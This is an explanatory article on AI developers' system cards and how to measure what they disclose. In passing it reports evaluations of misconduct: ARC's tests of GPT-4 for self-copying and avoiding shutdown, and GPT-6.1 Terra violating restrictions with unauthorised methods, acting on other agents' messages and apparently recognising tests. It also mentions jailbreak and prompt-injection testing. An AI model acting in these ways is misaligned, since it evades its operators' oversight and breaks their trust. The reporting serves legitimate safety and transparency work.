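# How much frontier AI developers disclose in their system cards

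## What is a system card, and how did it grow out of the 2019 model card?

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards when it releases the model. OpenAI and Anthropic use that name, while Google calls its comparable documents model cards. Some of these reports run to a few pages and others to more than three hundred, partly because some releases build on earlier ones. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), for example, explains that the image generator's core safeguards have the same foundations as those of version 2.0, with some additions. A developer releasing a new and more capable general-purpose model has far more to report.

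People outside the company read these documents because they can see little else of how a model was made. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) names users, insurers, investors and policymakers as groups that are affected by AI systems but have little means of scrutinising them. A firm that wants to build on a model reads them for more practical reasons. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the software company Red Hat, describes such a firm consulting a card to learn which uses the developer rules out, how reliable the system is on the topics that matter to the firm, and where a known weakness calls for an extra filter or a human check.

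Regulators and researchers also rely on the test results that developers report, often with nothing to compare them with. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported a score. Brundage and colleagues doubt that published material is reliable enough for this use, because it rarely gives precise test conditions and outsiders cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

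### The 2019 proposal

The system card grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. The nine researchers, most of them at Google, posted the paper in October 2018 and presented it at a conference in January 2019, which is why it is usually dated to 2019.

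Researchers had by then found bias in commercial systems for face detection, criminal justice and the filtering of toxic comments, but only after companies had put those systems to use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, noticed that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Whatever documentation came with these models gave buyers little warning. Makers of electronic components supply datasheets that give a part's performance under different test conditions, and Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models, with nine suggested sections.

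| Section | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when; its version, type, training method and licence; a contact address |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | The groups of people, instruments and surroundings across which performance may vary |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, the reasons for choosing them, and the method for estimating uncertainty |
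| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same details where possible; otherwise at least the spread of groups in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, uses that bear on health or safety, possible harms, steps taken against them |
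| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing, missing groups, advice on use |

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" devotes most of its argument to the quantitative analyses. An average can hide a failure on a small group, so the paper calls for results for individual groups and for combinations of groups. It explains the need for combinations with a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid argued that General Motors discriminated against Black women in its hiring. The judges noted that the company employed many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories, and reasoned that it could not have discriminated. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men. Similarly, a model can have acceptable error rates for women and for Black people but a bad one for Black women.

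The authors' sample card for a smile detector shows how this works in practice. The model sorts photographs of faces into smiling and not smiling. Under intended use the card has light applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles onto pictures, and it excludes the detection of emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged how faces looked and not what anyone felt. The authors ran the model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, split the results by age and gender, and reported four error rates for each group. With TP and FP for the model's correct and incorrect "smiling" answers, and TN and FN for its correct and incorrect "not smiling" answers, the rates are:

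- false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN): the share of unsmiling faces that the model marks as smiling;
- false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP): the share of smiling faces that it misses;
- false discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP): the share of its "smiling" answers that are wrong;
- false omission rate, FN / (FN + TN): the share of its "not smiling" answers that are wrong.

Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than the other groups, so the model's "smiling" label was less reliable for them. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, meaning the model missed a larger share of their real smiles. The paper concluded that the detector might suit picking out fun moments from a photo collection, but that using it on a diverse public might be unwise. The card also disclosed that the test did not capture race or skin type and treated gender as binary.

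Their other sample card, for a classifier of toxic comments, compares versions 1 and 5 of the model. Version 1 performed poorly on several identity terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did better after its developers worked to reduce the bias. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a reason to update the card with each new release.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) does not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and it allows them to keep the section on training data to a bare minimum. It acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty. It also warns that it is unlikely anyone will soon standardise the format tightly enough to prevent misleading results, and it recommends third-party audits alongside the cards. In 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued for auditing out of much the same concern.

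### Three meanings of "system card"

A model card describes a single model, but by 2022 large companies were running products in which many models worked together. In February of that year, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* introduced a prototype card for Instagram's feed ranking, which takes the posts a person has not yet seen from accounts they follow and orders them by how likely the person is to be interested. Meta went beyond the model card because the same model can serve different purposes. A classifier that predicts what is in a picture may help flag harmful content in one product and choose posts to recommend in another, and a card for the classifier alone would not show how each product uses it. Meta therefore documented the whole system, which it defined as a group of machine-learning models and other technologies that work together on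 a task.

*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, the accompanying technical paper by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes the design. A reader starts from an overview page with a diagram of the system's components and can open the model card of each model in it. Model cards became parts of a larger document. The reader can also follow a sample input through the system step by step, and may be able to change the input to see how the output responds. Meta wrote for ordinary users as well as experts, and worried that too much detail could help attackers reverse-engineer a system. Procope and colleagues envisaged giving different readers different levels of access. Meta has kept using the term in this sense. It later issued 22 such cards, 14 for Facebook and eight for Instagram, and last updated the *Instagram Feed AI system* card in June 2026.

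A month after Meta's post, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), two computer scientists at the University of Houston, used the term "system card" for a sheet showing the results of an audit. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* deals with software that helps to decide who gets credit or who is likely to reoffend. They drew up 56 criteria from the research literature and revised them with a panel of experts in law, policy and technology. They arranged the criteria in a grid by what is examined (data, model, code or the whole system) and by whether the criterion concerns development, assessment, mitigation or assurance. The audit produces a grade for each criterion, and the card displays the grades as coloured arcs on four concentric circles, from red for the worst to green for the best. A few criteria set an absolute minimum. For example, a system that runs without any human oversight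 fails on oversight, however harmless its use. Gursoy and Kakadiaris left the detailed grading standards to future work, which is a large omission because the colours mean little until auditors agree on how to assign them. Still, their card would have shown readers how a system measured up to a fixed list of criteria, rather than giving them the maker's own explanation as Meta's did.

The usage of "system card" that prevailed among developers of general-purpose models came from OpenAI. In April 2022 the company opened a limited preview of DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, and published a document titled "DALL·E 2 Preview - Risks and Limitations". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*, the document summarised initial findings on the model's risks, which ranged from disinformation and explicit images to gender and racial bias, and on the measures against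 them. A press article in the database quotes OpenAI's admission that even a harmless preview could motivate others to invest more in related technologies. The document's title doesn't include the term "system card", but OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, links to it under the file name "system-card".

The term "system card" took on its present sense with OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* of March 2023. In a footnote, OpenAI credits the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, Meta's post and its own DALL·E 2 document as forerunners. It adds that the "system" under analysis often includes measures outside the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Meta had used the word for a set of models that together produce a feed, whereas OpenAI used it for one model and the protections around it. The document was also much longer than the model cards Mitchell and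 colleagues had in mind, which were to run to two pages at most. A reader on the forum LessWrong, in the post *GPT-4*, put it at 60 pages.

### What general-purpose models changed

A smile detector has a single purpose, which determines what its model card must cover, including which groups matter, what counts as an error and which uses are out of scope. GPT-4 has no single purpose. People already used language models for web browsing, voice assistance and programming, and OpenAI could not know what else they would try. It therefore organised GPT-4's system card by risk instead of by use, under twelve headings that range from false statements and privacy to weapons and the economy. Unequal treatment of groups, the central concern of the 2019 proposal, became one of the twelve.

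Open-ended use also changed the evidence a developer needed. OpenAI could count how often the model produced forbidden content, but no table of right and wrong answers covers everything a language model might do. The company therefore brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for flaws by attacking the model, a practice known as red teaming. What red teamers find depends on who they are, and OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts leaned towards English-speaking, Western countries and probably towards the risks that academics and AI firms already focus on. It also warned that the card's examples were cherry-picked and that the card was not comprehensive. It could not have been comprehensive, because the developer of a general-purpose model has to decide which risks to look for, and two honest companies may decide differently, whereas the developer of a smile detector can fill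 in all nine sections of a model card and be more or less done.

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the longer paper that accompanied the system card, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, computing budget, dataset construction and training method, citing both competition and safety. Those omissions would leave the "model details" and "training data" sections of a 2019 model card nearly blank.

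OpenAI also tested GPT-4 for dangers that a smile detector does not pose. It had experts examine whether the model could help someone develop unconventional weapons, a form of severe misuse. It also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, to check for signs of possible loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at all three.

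Both are early instances of what developers now call a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Such a test is meant to measure the most a model can do, which may be far more than it does in ordinary use. The result therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through tools, extra computing time or versions that refuse less. If elicitation is weak, a low score is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for the task) and did not have access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to repeat the work on the final model, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge its abilities.

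Safeguards are measures to keep a capable model from doing harm. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use and restricting access. OpenAI called them mitigations in the GPT-4 system card and urged other developers to use several layers of them. Safeguards make any test result harder to interpret, because the same model can look dangerous without them and harmless with them. OpenAI often used an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards to illustrate the model's risks, then showed how the released version behaved.

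A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. The GPT-4 card only outlines the idea. OpenAI wrote that developers should have assurance of sufficient safety above a "safety critical threshold", but did not specify where that threshold lay or what would count as assurance. Developers have since tried to settle such matters in safety frameworks, which are written policies on which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that the safety tests in the company's cards follow it. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card to help buyers choose between models. Under a safety framework, the developer also has to justify its own decision about whether the model has reached a threshold and, if it has,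 whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

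## How do technical reports, model cards, system cards and addenda differ?

A developer that releases a model under a safety framework has several things to publish: how well the model performs, what harm it could do, which safeguards apply to it, and whether it reaches a capability threshold (the threshold verdict). Some developers put all this in one system card, while others spread it over several documents with overlapping names. The table sorts the documents by purpose because their titles don't reliably indicate it.

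| Type | Purpose | Usual content | What a reader must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | To explain how the developer built a model and how it performs | Design, data, training method, benchmark scores, sometimes a safety section | Safeguards around the released product; reasons for releasing it |
| Model card | To summarise a model in a short, structured form | Intended uses, limits, outline of the training data, main test results | Test methods; evidence for any threshold verdict |
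| System card | To report on a released model and the safeguards around it | Safety tests, dangerous-capability evaluations, safeguards, usually a threshold verdict | Details of how the developer built the model; the full text of the safety framework |
| Addendum or update | To report what has changed since an earlier card | New scores, new safeguards | Everything that has stayed the same |
| Framework report | To give the results of the tests that a safety framework requires | Thresholds, tests and a verdict for each severe risk | Everyday behaviour, such as false statements or needless refusals |
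| Risk report | To assess the developer's overall risk at intervals, across its models | Threats, safeguards and internal use of models | Full test results for any one release |

Anthropic publishes risk reports alongside its system cards. The 2019 proposal, which dealt with one model at a time, included nothing like them. According to Brundage and colleagues, a company might need a risk report because a model can cause harm without being released. They add that harm depends on hardware and management as well as software, so even a rigorous test of one component can mislead readers about the whole.

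### Titles and contents

OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a page that lists the company's release documents, shows how loosely it uses these names. In late 2026 the list included a model card, several system cards, a "system card addendum", two documents that begin "Addendum to" and an "October 2026 update". The model card is for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, the kind of single-purpose model that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. But *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a launch post on OpenAI's forum, also links to a "model card" for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model of September 2026, though OpenAI titled that document "system card".

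Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro is harder to classify. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares eight release documents from four developers. The Gemini card is short and covers intended use and limitations, as a model card should. Google also used it to describe safeguards and to state that the model had reached none of the critical capability levels in its safety framework. That content makes it a brief system card, though Google gave its reasoning about the capability levels in a separate framework report.

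A system card can also be mostly about the model alone, as much of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests, and its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse), without the safeguards that surround the model in use. It says that classifiers and other protections make jailbreaking much harder in practice. It ran the tests for users under 18 with the teen protections switched on, so one table can describe the bare model and the next the model with protections. The document is still a system card under the definition above, because it also describes OpenAI's safeguards, including the monitoring of outside customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, which can act through a user's connected applications, is closer to the literal meaning of "system", with a section on safeguards specific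 to the product.

Some documents of the other types are also hard to classify. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* omits so much about how the model was built that it serves only half the purpose of a technical report. Meta's *Safety & Preparedness Report* for its Muse Spark model sounds like a framework report and is organised around Meta's safety framework. As Samadi describes it, however, it also includes tests of everyday behaviour and content safety and compares the risk before and after safeguards, which makes it a system card. The distinction is less clear for risk reports, because a release document can also contain company-wide material. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes how it tightened internal controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and paused work that did not comply. The new controls covered similar models as well as Astra, so they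 could reasonably have appeared in a risk report.

Addenda vary most. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 so that it would respond better to people in distress, and published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on 27 October without a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) has sections on scientific abilities, dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards, including eight headings for biological and chemical tests. Its title does not identify the earlier card it supplements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the "October 2026 update" from the list, and its test sections are much like those of a full card.

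Some documents titled "system card" depend more on earlier documents than these addenda do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as similar to those of earlier models in the series, with a cybersecurity approach that builds on the one for GPT-5.3 Codex. A practical test for an addendum is whether readers need an earlier document to understand the safeguards and scores. By that test, GPT-5.4's card comes close to being an addendum, and Rosalind's may be more self-contained than its title suggests.

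### How an addendum inherits

A developer may rely on an earlier card for part of a new document's content, and that earlier card may rely on another. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes the safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 documents. The GPT-5.1 document was an addendum that gave new safety scores and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for most of the safeguards. Readers may thus have to go back two documents to learn how OpenAI protects GPT-5.2, and "largely" doesn't specify which details have changed.

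A more recent example is GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released on 26 October 2026 as a cheaper model for everyday computer work. OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day, although Terra's predecessor is GPT-5.6 Terra, not GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* compares the new model with both. Readers therefore need the GPT-5.6 card to find out whether Terra has become safer, and the Astra card for background to the new tests.

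Part of an addendum repeats familiar material. Terra's addendum, like Astra's card, has a section called "Model Data and Training", where OpenAI tends to reuse text. OpenAI's descriptions of how it trained GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Astra all begin "Like OpenAI's other models". Such a section makes a document more self-contained but may tell readers little about the particular model.

The new information in the addendum is in the tests that OpenAI repeated. The addendum has sections on harmful requests, users under 18, actions the model takes as an agent, images, jailbreaks, health and false statements. Others cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, and alignment, which here means whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits. OpenAI also included MentalHealthBench, which has no section in the Astra card's original table of contents.

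According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026), OpenAI reported that Terra violated restrictions in nearly 30% of simulated runs, using unauthorised methods. It also took unauthorised actions in 13.75% of cases after coming across messages from other AI agents. OpenAI's researchers found evidence that the model understood it was being tested.

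Those percentages are hard to interpret without the Astra card, where OpenAI explains how its alignment tests relate to Astra's training and which tests it built afterwards. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training and still fail in a new situation. OpenAI also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The Astra card has sections on internal deployment and "alignment values training", and Terra's addendum has neither. A reader interested in either subject has to start from what OpenAI wrote about Astra and judge how far it applies to Terra, a cheaper model that may have been trained differently.

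Even comparing scores directly takes some care. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the original runs. It also updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone comparing Terra with Astra needs to use the corrected health scores and check that both models' alignment scores come from the same version of each test. OpenAI cautions that scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest results, because policies, graders and datasets change.

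A developer can reuse its description of a test for a new model, but not its verdict on whether an earlier model reached a risk threshold. Astra was the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Terra at "High", the level below, for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. Neither verdict establishes GPT-6.1 Terra's level, because each is based on tests of a different model. A safeguard can also work less well on a model with different abilities, so a developer that reuses one still has to show that it is adequate.

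### What to compare

A fair comparison between developers has to use all the documents for a release, including the parts of earlier documents that they rely on, because comparing single documents penalises a developer that splits its reporting. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card, which Samadi puts at 124 pages, covers behaviour, dangerous capabilities, outside testing and the release decision. Google spread its account of Gemini 3 Pro over a short model card, a framework report and a supplement on test methods. Comparing the Gemini model card alone with Claude 4's card would make it look as if Google had hardly explained its verdict. Samadi found that the three Gemini documents together made a more serious public case than the model card alone.

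Counting repeated material can make a developer seem to disclose more than it did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a separate page about Astra, begins with the same text as the overview inside the system card, so counting both would credit OpenAI twice for one disclosure. OpenAI also published two cards for the same three GPT-5.6 models, one for the limited preview in June 2026 and another for the wider release in July. The June card listed five main safety findings, and the July card listed six. A comparison should count repeated material once and use the later version, keeping the earlier one as a record of what OpenAI had disclosed when the preview began.

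Deciding which documents belong in a model's set takes judgement. A launch post is usually marketing, but OpenAI's post on Terra has a section on safety and alignment, and any results there count as disclosure. A risk report that covers five models belongs in the set for each of them, but only its material on that model counts. A passage from an earlier document should count only if the developer has said that it still applies, because otherwise readers have to guess whether it does.

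Comparing whole sets of documents measures how much a developer has disclosed, but not how easily a reader can find it. Few people will read a whole set, so a company could put its good news in a four-page card and the awkward evidence in an appendix to another document, and still get full credit in the comparison. Samadi notes this weakness in split reporting, where the short card circulates and the more demanding evidence stays elsewhere.

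### Versions and page counts

It has also become harder to say what a set contains, because cards now change after publication. Readers could download the GPT-4 card and cite it by page. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, is a website with a change log and a separate address for each section, though the company also offers a PDF copy. Readers can now link to a single test, and OpenAI can correct a mistake without issuing a new document. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' web pages, preserved a notice that OpenAI had updated its GPT-5.5 card on 24 April 2026, the day after publication, to add information about safeguards for developers' access to the model.

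The Astra card changed more, with OpenAI adding six entries to the card's change log in September. Besides correcting the health scores, OpenAI rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a chart from that section to reduce confusion. The removal is recorded in the log, but readers need an older copy of the card to see the chart. Two people who cite "the GPT-6 Astra System Card" may be citing different numbers, so a careful citation needs the version's date as well as the title.

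Page counts have the same problem. In the PDF dated 3 September, the section on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework begins on page 71. By the end of the month, OpenAI had added appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra, so part of the card's growth was material about other releases. The web version has no pages, and an archive that saves only the announcement may miss nearly everything. OpenAI's announcement page for the GPT-5.2 card, for example, has a few sentences of introduction and a link to the card.

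## How can the depth of a system card be measured?

Depth is how much method, data and reasoning a card gives on the matters it covers, while completeness is how many of the relevant matters it covers. A card can have one without the other. For example, it may describe its biology tests over ten pages but omit privacy, or give each of twenty risks a single sentence. People have tried to measure these qualities by counting words or tests, scoring documents against a checklist, and asking experts for grades. These methods give such different results that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, ranks near the top on one and near the bottom on another.

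### Pages and words

Length is the easiest quality to measure, but the figures for the flagship releases of autumn 2026 are in different units. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on LessWrong, puts Anthropic's card for those two models at more than 200 pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that condenses such documents into trading cards, gives a word count for GPT-6 Astra. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists the conclusion on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at page 31, and cybersecurity comes after that.

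| Developer | Document | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | More than 200 pages |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra System Card, September 2026 | About 28,000 words; at least 71 pages in the first PDF |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report, October 2026 | More than 31 pages |

All the page figures are minimums, and Google's is probably far below the report's full length, so the table can't rank the three.

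Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), whose newsletter produced the trading cards, also counted about 476,000 words across 22 model and system cards in September 2026, in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. That is roughly 21,600 words per document. The post gives a higher average of about 30,700 words for the system cards alone, so shorter documents titled "model card" presumably bring the overall average down. The post doesn't state how many of the 22 are system cards, so the average length of the model cards can't be calculated. There can be at most 15 system cards, because 16 averaging 30,700 words would exceed the total. If there were 15, the other seven documents would average about 2,200 words, and if there were 12, the other ten would average almost 11,000.

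The average for system cards also depends heavily on one company. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for Astra, is 28,000 words, which is below the average. Anthropic's reports, which Campsie and colleagues found to be the longest, raise the average. The website has since grown to 28 entries, 16 of them for models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It lists Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 separately although one system card covers both, so a card could be counted twice.

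Word counts also include reused text, in Anthropic's cards as well as OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary in Anthropic's November card and earlier ones. The space given to each topic is somewhat more informative than the total. Google's report, for example, has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and about half of those cover whether the model reaches the critical capability levels in Google's safety framework. But page counts don't distinguish five pages of careful argument from five pages of mostly charts.

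### Counts of reported tests

Counting tests comes closer to measuring evidence. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. But it isn't obvious what should count as one test. In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes from the card, participants worked on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders rated how feasible the submissions were and estimated how many working days it would take to reproduce them without the model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said the same. A reader could count this as one exercise, two scenarios or several separate results.

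Counting headings is also an unreliable way to measure depth. Google's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has eight subsections, but they include an overview and a conclusion, and another, "Additional static evaluations", covers several tests. A developer could raise its count without running any new tests by giving each existing one its own heading.

Two cards can also report differently run tests under the same name. Developers choose which version of a benchmark to use, which of its tasks to include, and how much reasoning and which tools to allow the model. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a correction about one such setting on Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic first wrote that Fable 5 did best at "max effort", then corrected this to "high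 effort" two days after publication. If a second developer ran Vending-Bench at a different setting, the test would add one to that developer's count, but the two scores would not be properly comparable.

A count also gives useful and outdated tests the same weight. A benchmark on which most leading models score near the maximum adds a row to the table but hardly helps readers tell the models apart. Developers often write new tests for this reason, and Campsie and colleagues accept that a company's own test may be a good one. However, fewer of the company's results can then be compared with those in other developers' cards.

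### Checklists

A checklist sets out in advance what a developer should disclose, so it can reveal omissions that a count would miss. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) began by examining how developers organise their documents, using material on Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, together with 100 model cards from Hugging Face. It found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. Searching for a standard heading would therefore miss much of what developers disclose.

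The Atlas draws its checklist from the EU AI Act's documentation requirements and an earlier edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It weights the sections by their importance for safety and governance.

| Section | Items | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety evaluation | 9 | 25% |
| Critical risk | 5 | 20% |
| Model details | 9 | 15% |
| Model data | 3 | 15% |
| Intended use | 3 | 10% |
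| Inputs and outputs | 3 | 6% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 3 | 5% |
| Risk mitigations | 1 | 4% |

These items add up to 36, but the paper repeatedly gives the number as 23. The weights of the 36 sum to exactly 100%, so the longer list is complete. It is unclear which list was used for scoring, since the paper also describes running the system on 23 subsections.

Some of the weights are odd for a measure that puts safety first. Red-teaming results earn one point, while the token count (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes) earns two. The training dataset earns the most, at seven. No item covers elicitation, outside testing before release or the reasons for a threshold verdict, so a developer could get full marks and still leave readers unable to judge its main safety conclusion.

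For each item, the system searches the web for relevant passages in model cards, system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then use these passages to label the disclosure "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the system uses the majority label. The whole process cost less than $3 for 50 models. The paper doesn't specify how many points "mentioned" earns, or what happens when the three models choose three different labels. It also reports no comparison with human scores, which would show whether the language models can identify substantive disclosures.

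Mamirov and colleagues found that xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The largest losses across all the models were 148 points for deceptive behaviour, 124 for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and 116 for child safety. Each item is worth four points per model, so if the totals cover all 50 models, they lost 74% of the 200 available points on deception, 62% on hallucinations and 58% on child safety.

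*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer and stricter checklist of 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. The team scored 13 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

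The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this doesn't necessarily mean companies became less open, because the scoring and the group of companies both changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same. The team wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. It also raised its standards. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model can do, but it must now list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before.

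Newcomers can't explain the whole fall, because companies that had taken part before also lost points. Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Those companies also faced the new indicators, so their losses could reflect greater secrecy, a harder test or both. The clearest evidence of a real decline in disclosure comes from specific facts that a company used to disclose and then didn't. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the three highest scorers.

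Only 14 of the Index's 100 indicators cover capabilities, risks and the protections built into the model, which are the core of a system card. On these topics, the Index measures something like depth, because it scores whether a company published a result separately from whether outsiders could reproduce it. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four published risk results at release, and only IBM made its risk tests reproducible. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model trained on the questions may score higher than its capabilities justify.

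### Expert grades

Experts can judge the quality of a test better than a checklist can. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on expert judgement and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 edition, published in July, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June from system cards, research papers, policies, news reports and outside benchmarks. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

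Seven specialists in AI research and governance received the evidence, and each graded only their assigned domains. They gave each company a letter grade per domain against an absolute standard and chose their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Information Sharing | Overall |
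|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | D− | F |

Risk Assessment is the domain closest to the content of a system card. Its six indicators are dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, human uplift trials (experiments comparing how well people do a risky task with and without the model), independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. Information Sharing is less relevant, despite its name, because half of its ten indicators concern voluntary cooperation, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement against developing superintelligence for now.

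The Future of Life Institute's grades combine what a company does with what it discloses, so a company could describe a weak testing programme fully and honestly and still get a D. The institute acknowledges that outsiders often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take official reports as truthful. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of an A and a D.

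### Why xAI's scores differ so much

xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas and 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, both in late 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave it an F overall, placing it seventh of nine companies.

Part of the gap between the first two scores comes from which models were scored. Wan and colleagues scored xAI on Grok 3, which earned no points on the ten indicators for risks and built-in protections. The Atlas doesn't list the Grok models behind xAI's average, but it reviewed the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1 and found that the card concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks. xAI had evidently begun to disclose more. Even with all ten of those points, though, Grok 3 would have scored only 24.

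The choice of indicators matters more. A developer that reported everything about its safety tests, critical risks and protections, and nothing else, would get 49% in the Atlas but only about ten points in the Transparency Index. The Index gives 70 of its points to resources and to use after release, where xAI disclosed very little. Of Grok 3's 14 points, one was for computing resources, one for capabilities and four for the release process. The other eight were for policies on acceptable use and model behaviour, and for protections in products built on the model. It got no points for data acquisition, usage statistics or monitoring after release.

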